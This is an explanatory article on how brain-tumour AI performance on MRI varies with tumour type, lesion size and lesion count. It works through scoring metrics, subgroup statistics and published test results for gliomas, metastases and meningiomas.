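# How diagnostic AI for brain tumours varies with tumour type, lesion size and number of lesions, and what that means for clinical use

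## Three kinds of brain tumour and how AI results on them are scored

A brain tumour is an abnormal growth of cells inside the skull. Primary tumours begin in the brain or in the membranes around it. Metastases grow from cells shed by a cancer in the lung, breast, skin or another organ, and they are more common. In the United States, about 200,000 people a year are diagnosed with a metastatic brain tumour, compared with a little over 80,000 with a primary tumour of the brain or spinal cord, according to Sanvito, Kaufmann and colleagues (2023) in *Standardized brain tumor imaging protocols for clinical trials*.

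Doctors look for all of these tumours with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), and diagnostic AI is software that reads the scans. It is usually a neural network, a program that has learned from many scans on which specialists had already marked the tumour. The same program may do well on a patient with one large tumour and badly on a patient with many tiny ones, so a published result means little unless the reader knows which tumours were in the test and how the researchers calculated the score.

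### The MRI scan

An MRI examination produces several sets of images of the head, called sequences, four of which matter here. The T1-weighted sequence shows anatomy, along with any old blood or pigment that is naturally bright. The post-contrast T1-weighted sequence repeats this after an injection of gadolinium, a metal that brightens tissue where it leaks out of the blood vessels. The T2-weighted sequence makes watery tissue bright, including swelling and much tumour. FLAIR is a T2-weighted sequence that suppresses the signal from free fluid, so abnormal tissue next to the brain's fluid spaces stands out.

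Healthy brain vessels keep injected gadolinium in the bloodstream, but many tumours have leaky vessels. The gadolinium that escapes brightens the tumour on MRI, which is called contrast enhancement. Sanvito and colleagues cite measurements in which 30% of lesions had not reached peak brightness three and a half minutes after the injection, and the protocols they review specify a wait of four to eight minutes. Thin slices also help, because a small lesion can be missed in a thick one.

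### Glioma, metastasis and meningioma

Some researchers give a lesion's diameter in millimetres and others its volume in cubic centimetres. If a lesion is a sphere of diameter *d*, its volume is π*d*³/6, so doubling the diameter multiplies the volume by eight.

| Diameter | Volume |
|---|---|
| 3 mm | 0.014 cm³ |
| 5 mm | 0.065 cm³ |
| 10 mm | 0.52 cm³ |
| 20 mm | 4.2 cm³ |
| 27 mm | 10 cm³ |
| 30 mm | 14 cm³ |

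Real tumours are not spheres, gliomas least of all, so these conversions are rough.

**Gliomas** arise from the brain's supporting cells and range from slow-growing, low-grade tumours to glioblastoma, the most common malignant primary brain tumour. *Diagnostic imaging and emerging image-guided neurointervention in brain tumors* (Alam, Messer and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical glioblastoma as a mass with an irregular margin, uneven enhancement around a dead core, and a wide zone of swelling. Glioblastomas are usually large by the time they are scanned. Among the 64 patients in *Frequency and Prognostic Relevance of Volumetric MRI Changes*, the median enhancing volume before surgery was 30.5 cm³, equal to a sphere about 39 mm across, and the median volume of non-enhancing abnormality on T2 and FLAIR was 53.9 cm³. A low-grade glioma is bright on T2 and FLAIR but enhances little or not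 at all, so software that relies on enhancement has almost no signal to detect.

Most glioblastomas form one mass, but estimates of how many form several vary. Five of the 64 patients (8%) had multifocal disease at diagnosis. *Differentiation of multiple brain metastases and glioblastoma with multiple foci* (Müller, Khadhraoui and colleagues, 2024) cites 22–35%, but only 2–3% for glioblastomas whose separate patches have no visible connection on T2-weighted images. A program that counts separate enhancing areas may therefore report four lesions where a neurosurgeon would count one tumour.

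Nobody is likely to overlook a mass 39 mm across, but errors in a glioma's outline can affect treatment, because surgeons and radiotherapists plan around it. In a low-grade glioma, new enhancement can also be a sign that the tumour is becoming more aggressive, and missing it may delay treatment.

**Metastases** are typically small, round, well-defined and enhancing, and they often sit where the brain's grey and white matter meet. Their size and number vary with the clinic that supplied the scans. The 100 patients in *Stratified assessment of an FDA-cleared deep learning algorithm* were all treated with focused radiation, and their median lesion volume was 0.112 cm³ (about 6 mm across). They had a median of two metastases each, with a range of 1 to 52, and 30 of them had only one. At the two validation hospitals in *Deep learning-based metastasis detection in patients with lung cancer*, patients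 averaged 8.7 and 7.0 metastases each, and 82% and 76% of the lesions were under 5 mm.

Müller and colleagues compared 50 patients who had several metastases with 50 who had glioblastoma in several places. The median lesion diameter was 9 mm for metastases and 22 mm for glioblastoma. On average, 98% of a patient's metastases enhanced, compared with 77% of a patient's glioblastoma lesions. They also tried to grade how sharp each lesion's edge was, the feature textbooks use to distinguish the two tumours, but dropped the grading because their two neuroradiologists agreed too poorly. Edge sharpness is a fair rule of thumb, but it is unreliable for sorting cases into subgroups.

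The usual treatment for a limited number of metastases is stereotactic radiosurgery, which aims narrow beams at each lesion and spares the brain between. Someone must first find every lesion and trace it by hand, a slow job on which specialists differ, according to *Deep Learning for Detecting Brain Metastases on MRI*. A lesion that nobody marks gets no planned dose and keeps growing. In *A Deep Learning-Based Computer Aided Detection (CAD) System*, Fairchild, Salama and colleagues (2023) studied patients who had needed a second course of radiosurgery, checking their first planning scans for the lesions treated the second time. Of the 563 metastases in their collection, 72 had left some trace on the earlier scan but had not been picked out by clinicians. This is not a general miss rate, because some of those traces were too faint to call a metastasis on that scan alone, and the method cannot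 catch misses in patients who did not return for a second course.

**Meningiomas** grow from the membranes around the brain and push against it from outside. They usually have a sharp edge and a broad base on the membrane, and they enhance strongly and evenly. They make up 40.8% of primary brain tumours in the United States (Wang, Landry and colleagues, *Meningioma*, 2024). Most patients have just one. *Prognosis and histology of sporadic synchronous and metachronous meningiomas* reports more than one in 95 of 1,404 patients (7%), including cases where further tumours appeared during follow-up.

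Doctors often monitor a meningioma rather than treat it if it is 3 cm or less and causes no symptoms. The European schedule in *An Overview of Managements in Meningiomas* is a scan at six months, then every year until five years have passed, and every two years after that. In *Growth dynamics of untreated meningiomas*, 58.7% of tumours grew over a median of more than five years, 27.2% held steady and 14.0% shrank. Because this growth takes years, doctors have time to notice it, and missing an 8 mm meningioma usually harms the patient far less than missing an 8 mm metastasis. A false alarm may do more harm than the miss, since it can start years of follow-up scans and worry.

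### Four tasks for software

In detection, the program marks each place where it calculates that a lesion is present. This task matters most for metastases. In segmentation, it outlines the tumour by labelling every voxel (the three-dimensional version of a pixel) as tumour or not, which is hardest for gliomas. In classification, it names the tumour type. This is hardest when a single metastasis looks like a glioblastoma, which needs different treatment.

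The fourth task is newer. Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting brain tumour enhancement from non-contrast MR imaging with artificial intelligence*, trained models to predict which tissue would enhance from T1, T2 and FLAIR scans alone. They used post-contrast images only to establish the correct answers. Predicting enhancement this way could be useful because some patients are allergic to the gadolinium contrast agent or have failing kidneys, and doctors would rather not give it repeatedly to children who need frequent scans. Such a model could flag the patients for whom an injection is likely to be worthwhile.

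A program's performance on one task is little guide to its performance on another. It can find a tumour but outline it inaccurately, or outline it accurately but misidentify its type.

### The scores

Suppose researchers run a detection program on 20 scans. Ten come from patients with metastases, who have 40 lesions between them, and ten come from people with none. The program correctly marks 30 of the 40 lesions. It also places 10 marks where there is no lesion, eight on the scans of patients with metastases and one each on the scans of two people without.

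Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the program finds. Counted by lesion, it is 30 out of 40, or 75%. A common rule for counting by patient credits the program if it finds at least one of the patient's lesions. If it does so for nine of the ten patients, its sensitivity by patient is 90% on the same 20 scans. Sensitivity by patient is the relevant measure when the program is used to decide whether someone needs a specialist at all, and sensitivity by lesion is relevant when it is used to make sure a radiosurgery plan is complete.

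Specificity is the share of cases without the finding that the program correctly classes as negative. Here that is eight of the ten people without metastases, or 80%. Specificity has no natural per-lesion version, because nobody can count all the places where a lesion could have been but wasn't. Detection studies instead report false positives per scan, which here is 10 false marks over 20 scans, or 0.5. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to choosing scores for image analysis, recommends this measure for detection tasks.

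Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Counted by patient, it is (90% + 80%) / 2, or 85%. It prevents a program from scoring well just because most test cases have the same answer. Of the 1,109 cases that Ruffle and colleagues held back for testing, 992 contained enhancing tumour. A program that always reported enhancing tumour would be right in 89% of them, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as a coin toss.

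The Dice score measures how closely the program's outline matches the reference outline. It is twice the volume the two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes. One patient in the example has a metastasis 20 mm across and three more of 5 mm each. The reference volume is 4.19 cm³ for the large lesion plus about 0.20 cm³ for the small ones, or 4.39 cm³. The program outlines only the large lesion, with a volume of 4.19 cm³, of which 3.8 cm³ is in the right place. The Dice score is (2 × 3.8) / (4.19 + 4.39), or 0.89.

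On this one scan the program has a sensitivity of 100% by patient and 25% by lesion, and a Dice score that most readers would call good. If it had also found and perfectly traced the other three lesions, the Dice score would have risen only to 0.91. *Universal Loss Reweighting to Balance Lesion Size Inequality* (2020) averages the Dice score over the lesions that the program found, weighting each equally, and measures detection separately. A reader who looks only at this average will not learn that the program missed three lesions.

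Scoring by patient can count a missed tumour as a success. This happens when a program misses a patient's only metastasis but marks a harmless blood vessel on the same scan, and a loose scoring rule accepts any mark on a patient with disease. Ruffle and colleagues guarded against this by also reporting how many cases reached a Dice score of 0.3, below which they considered the program's location of the tumour clinically unreliable. They called 0.5 good and 0.7 excellent.

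Most programs calculate a probability for each spot and mark the spot only if the probability passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but also produces more false marks, so sensitivity is hard to interpret without the number of false positives per scan. Some researchers plot the two against each other across the whole range of thresholds. For yes-or-no questions about a patient, the corresponding summary is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the program gives a random patient with the finding a higher score than a random patient without it. The area is 1 for a perfect program and 0.5 for guessing.

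### Accuracy and benefit

All of these scores can describe software working alone, but in hospitals a radiologist usually reads the scan with the program's marks on the screen. So how accurate the software is on a subgroup, such as metastases under 5 mm, is a separate question from how much better doctors do on that subgroup with the software than without it.

Suppose a radiologist finds 80 of 100 small metastases and a program also finds 80. The program's accuracy is 80% whichever ones it finds. If it finds the same 80, it adds nothing to the radiologist's count. If its 80 include the 20 that the radiologist missed, the two together could find all 100, provided the radiologist believes the right marks and dismisses the wrong ones.

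A highly accurate program can therefore bring almost no benefit. One that finds every large glioblastoma shows radiologists what they can already see, although it may still save them time. A less accurate program can help more if it works on cases that doctors find difficult. Measuring the benefit takes an experiment in which doctors read cases with and without the program. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven radiologists on predicting enhancement, and scored the radiologists and the model both alone and with each other's help. The model alone reached a balanced accuracy of 0.824. The radiologists improved from 0.698 without the model to 0.743 with it, which closed just over a third of the gap.

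Tests on stored scans can partly show whether a program would help radiologists. Fairchild and colleagues included metastases that clinicians had overlooked, so they could check whether their program found them, which an ordinary test set cannot show. But stored scans do not record how a radiologist would have reacted to the program's marks.

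## How size, number and case mix change a score by arithmetic alone

Some score gaps between subgroups come from geometry and counting, and would appear even if a program worked equally well on every kind of tumour. Knowing how large these gaps can be helps in interpreting test results.

### The same error on small and large lesions

Take a spherical lesion of radius *r* millimetres, and suppose a program outlines it 0.5 mm too small all the way round. The program's outline is then a smaller sphere inside the true one, and the volume they share is the smaller sphere itself. The constants cancel, which leaves:

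Dice = 2(*r* − 0.5)³ / (*r*³ + (*r* − 0.5)³)

Suppose a model outlines a spherical lesion 0.5 mm inside its true edge, an error of half a voxel on a scan with 1 mm voxels. For a lesion 5 mm across, the true radius is 2.5 mm and the outlined radius is 2 mm, so the Dice score is (2 × 2³) / (2.5³ + 2³), or 0.68. For a lesion 30 mm across, the same error gives a score of 0.95.

| Diameter | Dice, outline 0.5 mm too small | Dice, outline 1 mm too small |
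|---|---|---|
| 3 mm | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| 5 mm | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 10 mm | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 20 mm | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 30 mm | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The score depends only on the ratio of the error to the radius, so a 1 mm error on a 10 mm lesion lowers it as much as a 0.5 mm error on a 5 mm lesion. On the scale that Ruffle and colleagues used, where 0.7 is excellent and 0.5 is good, the score with a 0.5 mm error is excellent for a 10 mm lesion but falls short of good for a 3 mm lesion.

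*Sex-based Bias Inherent in the Dice Similarity Coefficient* (Häntze, Buser and colleagues, 2025) measured the same effect on real anatomy. The study took outlines of organs and other structures on the scans of 25 men and 25 women and shifted every edge by 1 mm, once outwards and once inwards. The errors were therefore identical for every structure, and none came from a model. The lungs and liver still scored 0.97, but the right adrenal gland scored 0.72. Women's organs are smaller on average, so for small structures the women's scores were about 0.03 lower than the men's, and 0.06 lower with a 3 mm shift.

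By the same reasoning, a program that traces edges equally well on all tumours should score lower on metastases than on glioblastomas. *Metrics reloaded* recommends adding a boundary-based score such as the normalised surface distance, the share of the two surfaces that lies within a chosen tolerance of each other. With a tolerance of 1 mm, every outline in the middle column of the table would score a perfect 1.

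### Training on overlap

Lesion size also affects what a network learns. During training, a network adjusts its internal settings to reduce the loss, a measure of how far its output is from the specialists' outlines. The usual loss combines the Dice score with an error summed over all voxels, so larger lesions influence training more.

The Dice score barely drops when a program misses a small lesion, so training does little to correct the miss. If an output is perfect except that it omits one lesion holding a fraction *s* of the total lesion volume, its Dice score is 1 − *s*/(2 − *s*) (Luu, Pavlovskiy and Tuchinov, 2026, *Component-Adaptive and Lesion-Level Supervision for Improved Small Structure Segmentation in Brain MRI*). For a lesion with 1% of the volume, the score is 0.995.

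Luu and colleagues tested the consequences on multiple sclerosis, which causes small lesions throughout the brain. Their standard network gave almost no response to most of the small lesions it missed, so lowering the threshold could not recover them. Four other network designs trained with the same loss did not find more of the small lesions.

One remedy is size-aware sampling, which shows the network small lesions more often than they occur. Taking this to the extreme, by training only on small lesions, does not work well. In *Automated Lesion Segmentation of Stroke MRI Using nnU-Net*, Truzman, Lambon Ralph and Halai (2026) trained one model only on stroke lesions under 5 cm³ and another only on larger ones. On small lesions, the small-lesion model reached a Dice score of 0.57 and the large-lesion model 0.54. On large lesions, the small-lesion model scored 0.07.

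Another remedy is to change the loss so that small lesions count for more, most directly by weighting each voxel by the inverse of its lesion's size. Kundu, Kofler and colleagues (2026), in *Instance Awareness of Multi-class Semantic Segmentation Loss Functions*, tried this on BraTS-METS 2025, a public set of metastasis scans on which programs must label several tissue types at once. For lesions under 0.5 cm³, a combined score for finding and outlining fell from 0.229 to 0.041, because the weights differed by factors of thousands and training became unstable. Calculating a separate loss for each lesion and averaging them raised the score only slightly, from 0.229 to 0.241, while lesions over 5 cm³ scored about 0.70 with the same method. Part of that gap again comes from geometry, since a lesion counted as found only if its Dice score reached 0.5, which is harder for small lesions.

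Bouteille, Jaus and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look Closer*, divided the brain into territories, one around each lesion, and gave every territory equal weight in the training loss. On 105 scans with metastases, per-lesion sensitivity for the smallest quarter of lesions rose from 38% to 51%, while the overall Dice score stayed at 0.675. On glioma scans, the same loss reduced precision, the share of the program's marks that are real lesions, from 77% to 5%. A glioma is often one large mass with a few stray specks in the reference outline, and this loss penalises missing a speck much more than marking a false one.

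Luu and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalises any lesion in which the network gives no voxel a high probability. A single high-probability voxel removes the penalty, whatever the lesion's size. Together with a term that balances large and small lesions, it raised sensitivity for small lesions from 79.6% to 87.3% (95% confidence interval for the gain, 3 to 16 points), while the Dice score stayed similar. It also produced more small false positives, most of which a size filter could remove. The main test set had only six patients, but the gain also appeared in 47 others.

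### When a lesion counts as found

Sensitivity depends on overlap, as Dice does, so it may be less safe for small lesions than it seems. Scorers use overlap to decide whether a mark and a real lesion are the same object. A common criterion is intersection over union (IoU), the volume the two share divided by the total volume they cover together. It carries the same information as Dice, since IoU = Dice / (2 − Dice).

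If the outline is 0.5 mm too small on every side, the IoU is 0.90 for a 30 mm lesion, 0.51 for a 5 mm lesion and 0.30 for a 3 mm lesion. If a lesion counts as found only when the IoU is above 0.5, the program has found the 5 mm lesion and missed the 3 mm one, although it marked both in the right place. With a threshold of 0.1, it has found both. A study with a strict threshold will therefore report a steeper fall in sensitivity as lesions get smaller than a study with a loose one, even for the same program on the same scans.

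*Metrics reloaded* recommends a lower overlap threshold when lesions are small or vary widely in size, when images are three-dimensional, when the reference outlines are uncertain, or when the aim is to establish that a lesion exists. All of these apply to metastases. It recommends a higher threshold when lesions are crowded together or exact position matters. It also warns against the loosest rule, which accepts any overlap, because one very large mark could then count as finding a lesion it only touches. An alternative is to require the program to place a point inside the lesion or near its centre.

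A small difference in overlap near the threshold for a match can change a score a lot. *Adaptive Post-Processing Drives Instance-Level Detection in Stroke Lesion Segmentation* (2026) describes a stroke scan on which the best overlap was 0.209, below the required 0.25, so the competition's software recorded a Dice score of zero. Without that rule, the score would have been 0.380. In Kundu and colleagues' tests, the standard model's score for recognising lesions fell from 0.598 when almost any overlap counted as a match to 0.494 when a match required a Dice score of 0.5.

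A study also needs a rule for matching the program's marks to lesions when the pairing is ambiguous. If one mark covers two neighbouring metastases, one-to-one matching counts one as found and the other as missed, while a rule that lets a mark match several lesions counts both as found. The choice doesn't affect scores for patients with a single lesion, but it may have a large effect for patients with many.

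Before scoring, evaluators in the BraTS 2023 competition thicken both outlines by 2 voxels and drop lesions smaller than 5 voxels, according to *Automated Detection of Multiple Sclerosis Lesions on 7-tesla MRI* (2026). With 1 mm voxels, thickening raises the IoU of the 3 mm lesion above from 0.30 to 0.63. It can also merge neighbouring lesions into one.

Size filters also affect scores. The metastasis detector in *Scale-Aware 3D Deep Learning for Robust Brain Metastasis Detection in Multimodal MRI* (2026) discards marks smaller than 0.010 cm³, the volume of a sphere about 2.7 mm across, so even a perfect outline of a 2.5 mm metastasis would count as a miss. The developers acknowledge this limitation and warn that their scores are not interchangeable with the official BraTS scores.

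Even the number of real lesions depends on how a lesion is defined. *MIRTO* (2026), a protocol for testing software that flags abnormal areas on brain MRI, compares definitions that differ in the smallest volume they count and in how voxels must touch to belong to the same lesion. The number of reference lesions ranges from 440 to 5,473 across these definitions, while the number the software finds barely changes. Sensitivity per lesion could therefore differ roughly twelvefold with the same software.

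### Several lesions in one patient

Suppose a program finds each lesion with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all *n* lesions in a patient is 0.9ⁿ, and the chance that it finds at least one is 1 − 0.1ⁿ.

| Lesions in the patient | Chance of finding all | Chance of finding at least one | Average number missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 81% | 99% | 0.2 |
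| 5 | 59% | over 99.9% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 35% | over 99.9% | 1 |
| 20 | 12% | over 99.9% | 2 |

As the number of lesions rises, the program therefore becomes more likely to detect that a patient has metastases but less likely to find every lesion for a radiosurgery plan. To have a 90% chance of finding all the lesions in a patient with ten, it would need a per-lesion sensitivity of about 99%.

Misses probably cluster in some patients rather than occurring independently, though, because one patient's lesions share a scanner, a gadolinium injection, any head movement and usually a primary cancer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program finds every lesion on the half of scans that are sharp and 80% of lesions on the half that are blurred. Average sensitivity by lesion is still 90%, but the chance of finding all ten lesions in a patient is 55%, rather than the 35% expected if misses were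 independent. All the misses are in patients with blurred scans, who have two missed lesions each on average. However, patients with many metastases may also have smaller ones. The assumed sensitivity of 90% would then be too high for those patients, and the table would overstate the chance of finding every lesion.

Clustering of lesions within patients also affects how researchers should average. If a program finds 20 of one patient's 40 metastases and the single metastasis in each of nine other patients, pooling all the lesions gives a sensitivity of 29 out of 49, or 59%, which mostly reflects the first patient. Averaging the ten patients' sensitivities gives 95%. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2024) lists ignoring this kind of nested data as a common mistake. The *Metrics reloaded* group generally recommends calculating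 the score within each image or patient first, because lesions in the same patient are not independent. A confidence interval that treats the 49 lesions as independent would be too narrow.

The share of a program's marks that are real also depends on the number of lesions. Suppose a program finds 90% of lesions and places two false marks on every scan. About nine of its eleven marks are real in a patient with ten lesions, but at most one of three is real in a patient with one lesion. A radiologist would have good reason to trust the marks more in the first patient, though the program's false positives per scan are the same in both.

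### Tumour type and size mix

Meningiomas, metastases and gliomas differ in typical size, so a difference in scores between tumour types may be due to size, an effect called confounding. In an invented example, a program finds 60% of small lesions and 95% of large ones, whatever the tumour type. If 60% of the metastases in its test set are small but only 6% of the meningiomas are, it will find about 74% of the metastases and 93% of the meningiomas.

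| | Small lesions found | Large lesions found | All lesions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 metastases | 360 of 600 (60%) | 380 of 400 (95%) | 740 (74%) |
| 1,000 meningiomas | 36 of 60 (60%) | 893 of 940 (95%) | 929 (93%) |

The last column shows a 19-point gap between the two tumour types, even though tumour type has no effect. A developer who read only that column might collect more metastasis scans for training, when the data are short of small lesions.

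Standardising by size corrects for this. The analyst chooses one mix of small and large lesions and uses it to weight each group's results for the two sizes. If half the lesions in that mix are small, both groups score (0.5 × 60%) + (0.5 × 95%), or 77.5%, and the gap disappears.

Standardising can also reveal a difference that the raw figures hide. If the program in the invented example found only 40% of small meningiomas, with the other numbers unchanged, its raw score for meningioma would drop by about a point, to 92%, still far above the 74% for metastasis. Applying the metastasis size mix to both groups would reverse the ranking, with 62% for meningioma and 74% for metastasis.

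Standardisation works only if the test set has enough lesions of each combination of tumour type and size. With 100 meningiomas instead of 1,000, only six would be small, and finding four of those six rather than two would raise the standardised score from 58% to 78%. With no small meningiomas, standardising would require guessing. Broad size bands can also distort the comparison, because the "small" metastases may be smaller than the "small" meningiomas. Narrower bands help, as does a statistical model that treats size as a continuous measurement.

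Truzman and colleagues trained one model on a large collection of stroke scans and another on a Cambridge collection of stroke, tumour and other lesions, then tested each on the other's data. The Cambridge model scored 0.50 on the stroke collection, and the stroke model scored 0.73 on the Cambridge one. When they repeated the comparison using a subset of the stroke collection with the same spread of lesion volumes as the Cambridge one, the scores became 0.63 and 0.66, a difference that chance could explain. The rise from 0.50 to 0.63 is the clearer evidence that case mix affects scores, because the same model was tested on a different mix of cases. The fall from 0.73 to 0.66 may be partly because the new stroke model was trained on only 204 scans instead of 655.

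A clinic whose patients have the same size mix as the test set should expect the raw score, whatever the reason for it. The standardised score is the right one for judging whether tumour type itself matters, or for predicting performance in a clinic with a different mix.

### Chance

Even after standardising, a gap between subgroups may be due to chance. Suppose that radiologists' sensitivity rises by 8 percentage points on metastases and 5 points on meningiomas when they use a program, and that each estimate has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 3 points. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if there were no true effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Here it is 0.008 for metastases and 0.10 for meningiomas. These results don't show that the program helps with metastases but not with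 meningiomas, because the 3-point gap between the two estimates may be due to chance.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because neither p-value compares the two groups. A test for interaction does. The difference between the improvements is 3 points, and its standard error is √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 points. The p-value for the difference is about 0.48, so the data give no good reason to think that the program helps more in one group than in the other. (This simple formula assumes that the two estimates are independent. If the same radiologists read both groups, the analysis has to allow for that.)

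The same pattern occurs in published medical research. *Effectiveness of dual active ingredient insecticide-treated nets in preventing malaria*, a systematic review, reports a rate ratio of 0.79 (confidence interval 0.66 to 0.95) for rural settings and 0.83 (0.67 to 1.03) for mixed settings. A ratio below 1 favours the newer nets. Only the rural result is significant, because its interval excludes 1. The test for a difference between the settings gave a p-value of 0.94.

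Interaction tests have low power. If a study splits its cases into two equal halves, the difference between the halves has twice the standard error of the overall result, so detecting a subgroup difference as large as the overall effect takes about four times as many cases. A trial just large enough to show that AI help works will usually be too small to show for whom it works best, and a non-significant interaction test is weak evidence that the benefit is equal across subgroups.

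Testing many subgroups can make chance variation look like a real difference. Three tumour types, three size bands and two categories of lesion count make 18 cells. If there were no real differences and an analyst ran an independent test in each cell, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or 60%. Sensitivity also varies more by chance when cells are small. A program that truly finds 90% of lesions has a 7% chance of finding seven or fewer out of ten. If its true sensitivity were 90% in all 18 cells and each contained ten lesions, the chance that at least one cell would show a sensitivity of 70% or less would be 73%. The cell with the lowest score would probably be a different one in the next test.

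Researchers who judge clinical trials have published criteria for deciding which subgroup claims to believe. One widely used set is the Instrument for assessing the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN), which the authors of *Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics* plan to apply to cancer drug trials. Its version for randomised trials has five core questions:

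- Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference in advance?
- Does earlier evidence support it?
- Does a test for interaction suggest that chance is an unlikely explanation?
- Did the researchers test only a few subgroups, or allow for the number in their analysis?
- If the subgroups come from a continuous measurement, did the researchers avoid arbitrary cut-off points?

The last question matters for lesion size because an analyst who tries cut-offs of 5, 8 and 10 mm and reports the most striking one has run three tests. *Subgroup Analysis of Trials Is Rarely Easy (SATIRE)* reproduces an older list of eleven criteria, one of which is whether the difference is independent of other subgroup effects. This criterion addresses the same confounding problem, so a claim that AI helps more with one tumour type should hold up after adjusting for size.

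ICEMAN concerns differences in treatment effect, so it fits claims about how much AI help improves doctors' results better than claims about the software's accuracy alone, though most of its questions are useful for both. A claim that small lesions score worse is more credible from the start because geometry already predicts it, while a surprising claim about one tumour type in one size band needs stronger evidence. If a paper reports subgroups without an interaction test, readers can often calculate one from the published intervals, as the reviewers did in *Systematic evaluation of subgroup analyses of inhaled treprostinil in pulmonary hypertension*. The malaria review rated the credibility of its rural-versus-mixed difference as very low, but added that ICEMAN is not meant to rule out a true difference.

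## Tests of AI models on meningioma, glioma and metastasis scans

Software can be expected to score lower on metastases than on larger tumours because of the arithmetic of scoring small lesions. To measure the gap and find out whether anything besides size contributes, researchers have to run the same program on several tumour types and score it the same way each time.

### A model that predicts enhancement without contrast

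Ruffle and colleagues at University College London (UCL) ran one of the largest tests of this kind on their model, which predicts enhancement without gadolinium. They collected 11,089 scanning sessions from 8,548 patients in ten datasets. Nine of the datasets were public, and the tenth came from patients treated for glioma at the National Hospital for Neurology and Neurosurgery (NHNN) in London between 2006 and 2024.

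The team trained three kinds of network on scans from 90% of the patients to outline the tissue that would enhance, then tested them on 1,109 scans from the other 10%. The best was nnU-Net, a widely used program that adapts its design to the data. It predicted enhancement in 91.5% of the test scans that had it and no enhancement in 74.4% of those that did not, a balanced accuracy of 0.830. The other two networks reached 0.748 and 0.711.

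Eleven radiologists tried the same task on 564 of the test scans, without knowing the patients' histories. Their majority vote had a balanced accuracy of 0.717, compared with 0.833 for the model on the same scans. The model was right on 109 of the 143 scans where the two disagreed. Radiologists normally read enhancement directly from post-contrast images, so this result is weak evidence of their everyday skill. It also doesn't show how much a model's help benefits radiologists, which *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* tested.

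The table breaks down the 992 test scans that did contain enhancing tumour, with intervals calculated from the counts.

| Tumour group | Enhancing test scans | Reached Dice 0.3 | 95% interval | Reached Dice 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meningioma | 100 | 93 (93%) | 86–97% | 85% |
| Glioma before surgery | 691 | 526 (76%) | 73–79% | 52% |
| Metastasis | 70 | 52 (74%) | 63–83% | 30% |
| Glioma after surgery | 111 | 82 (74%) | 65–81% | 30% |
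| Children's tumours | 20 | 9 (45%) | 26–66% | 15% |

Performance was worst on children's scans, but with 20 tested, the true success rate could be anywhere from a quarter to two thirds. Only 352 of the 11,089 scans came from children, and their tumours often show different enhancement patterns from those in adults.

The gap between meningioma and metastasis is about 19 points at the Dice 0.3 level, with a standard error of √(0.93 × 0.07/100 + 0.743 × 0.257/70), or 5.8 points. The 95% interval is about 7 to 30 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be modest or very large. At the Dice 0.7 level the gap widens to 55 points, though some widening would be expected from geometry alone.

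### How much of the gap is size

Ruffle and colleagues sorted every failure by cause. Of the 18 metastasis scans with a Dice score below 0.3, nine had less than 0.5 cm³ of enhancing tumour, the volume of a sphere about 1 cm across. They classed the other nine as atypical enhancement, such as a faint or incomplete rim. Of the seven meningioma failures, three had small tumours and four had atypical enhancement.

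Leaving out the failures on small lesions gives 52 successes out of 61 for metastasis (85%) and 93 out of 97 for meningioma (96%). This narrows the gap from 19 percentage points to 11, with an interval of about 1 to 20, so small lesions seem to account for a little under half of it. The calculation is crude because it removes the small lesions on which the model failed but keeps any on which it succeeded, so the success rates for larger lesions are at most 85% and 96%.

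Size could still explain some of the remaining 11 points, because the single band for everything above 0.5 cm³ groups a 1 cm³ metastasis with a 20 cm³ meningioma. The datasets could also be responsible. All 100 meningiomas came from one public collection and all 70 metastases from another, and different hospitals and specialists prepared the two, so any difference in scan quality or in the care taken over the tumour outlines would look like a difference between tumour types. The number of training scans (900 meningiomas, 669 metastases) is a less likely cause, since the study found no significant link between a tumour group's training numbers and its score, though with only five groups it could have missed one.

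The study also grouped scans by the shape of the enhancement. It classed the enhancement as multiple if it had three or more separate parts, or two parts with the larger making up less than 80% of the volume. Dice scores differed between the shape groups (p < 0.0001). But a glioblastoma with a broken rim can fall into the same group as four metastases, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of having several lesions.

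### The size curve

To describe the effect of size across all tumours, the study fitted this formula, in which *V* is the volume:

log-odds of success = 1.713 × log₁₀(*V*) − 4.786

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A tenfold increase in volume multiplies the odds by 5.5 (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 7.0), which adds 1.713 to their natural logarithm. Between 1 cm³ and 10 cm³, for example, the odds rise from 1.4 to 7.9, and the chance of success rises from 59% to 89%.

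These figures assume that *V* is in cubic millimetres, which means the model reaches a 50% success rate at 0.62 cm³, the volume of a sphere about 11 mm across. If *V* were in cubic centimetres, the model would not reach 50% until the tumour measured 622 cm³, around half the volume of a brain.

According to the text of the same study, the success rate is roughly 50% for lesions of about 0.01 cm³ (under 3 mm across) and above 90% for lesions of 2 cm³ or more. But the formula gives 4% and 70% for those two volumes.

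The likely reason is that the study uses two definitions of success. One of its charts requires a Dice score of 0.3, while another accepts any overlap between the model's outline and the real enhancement. According to the caption, this is why the charts show different detection rates for small lesions. Suppose a lesion fills 10 voxels and the model outlines 100 voxels that include all 10. The model has found the lesion under the looser rule, but its Dice score is (2 × 10) / (10 + 100), or 0.18, so it fails under the stricter one.

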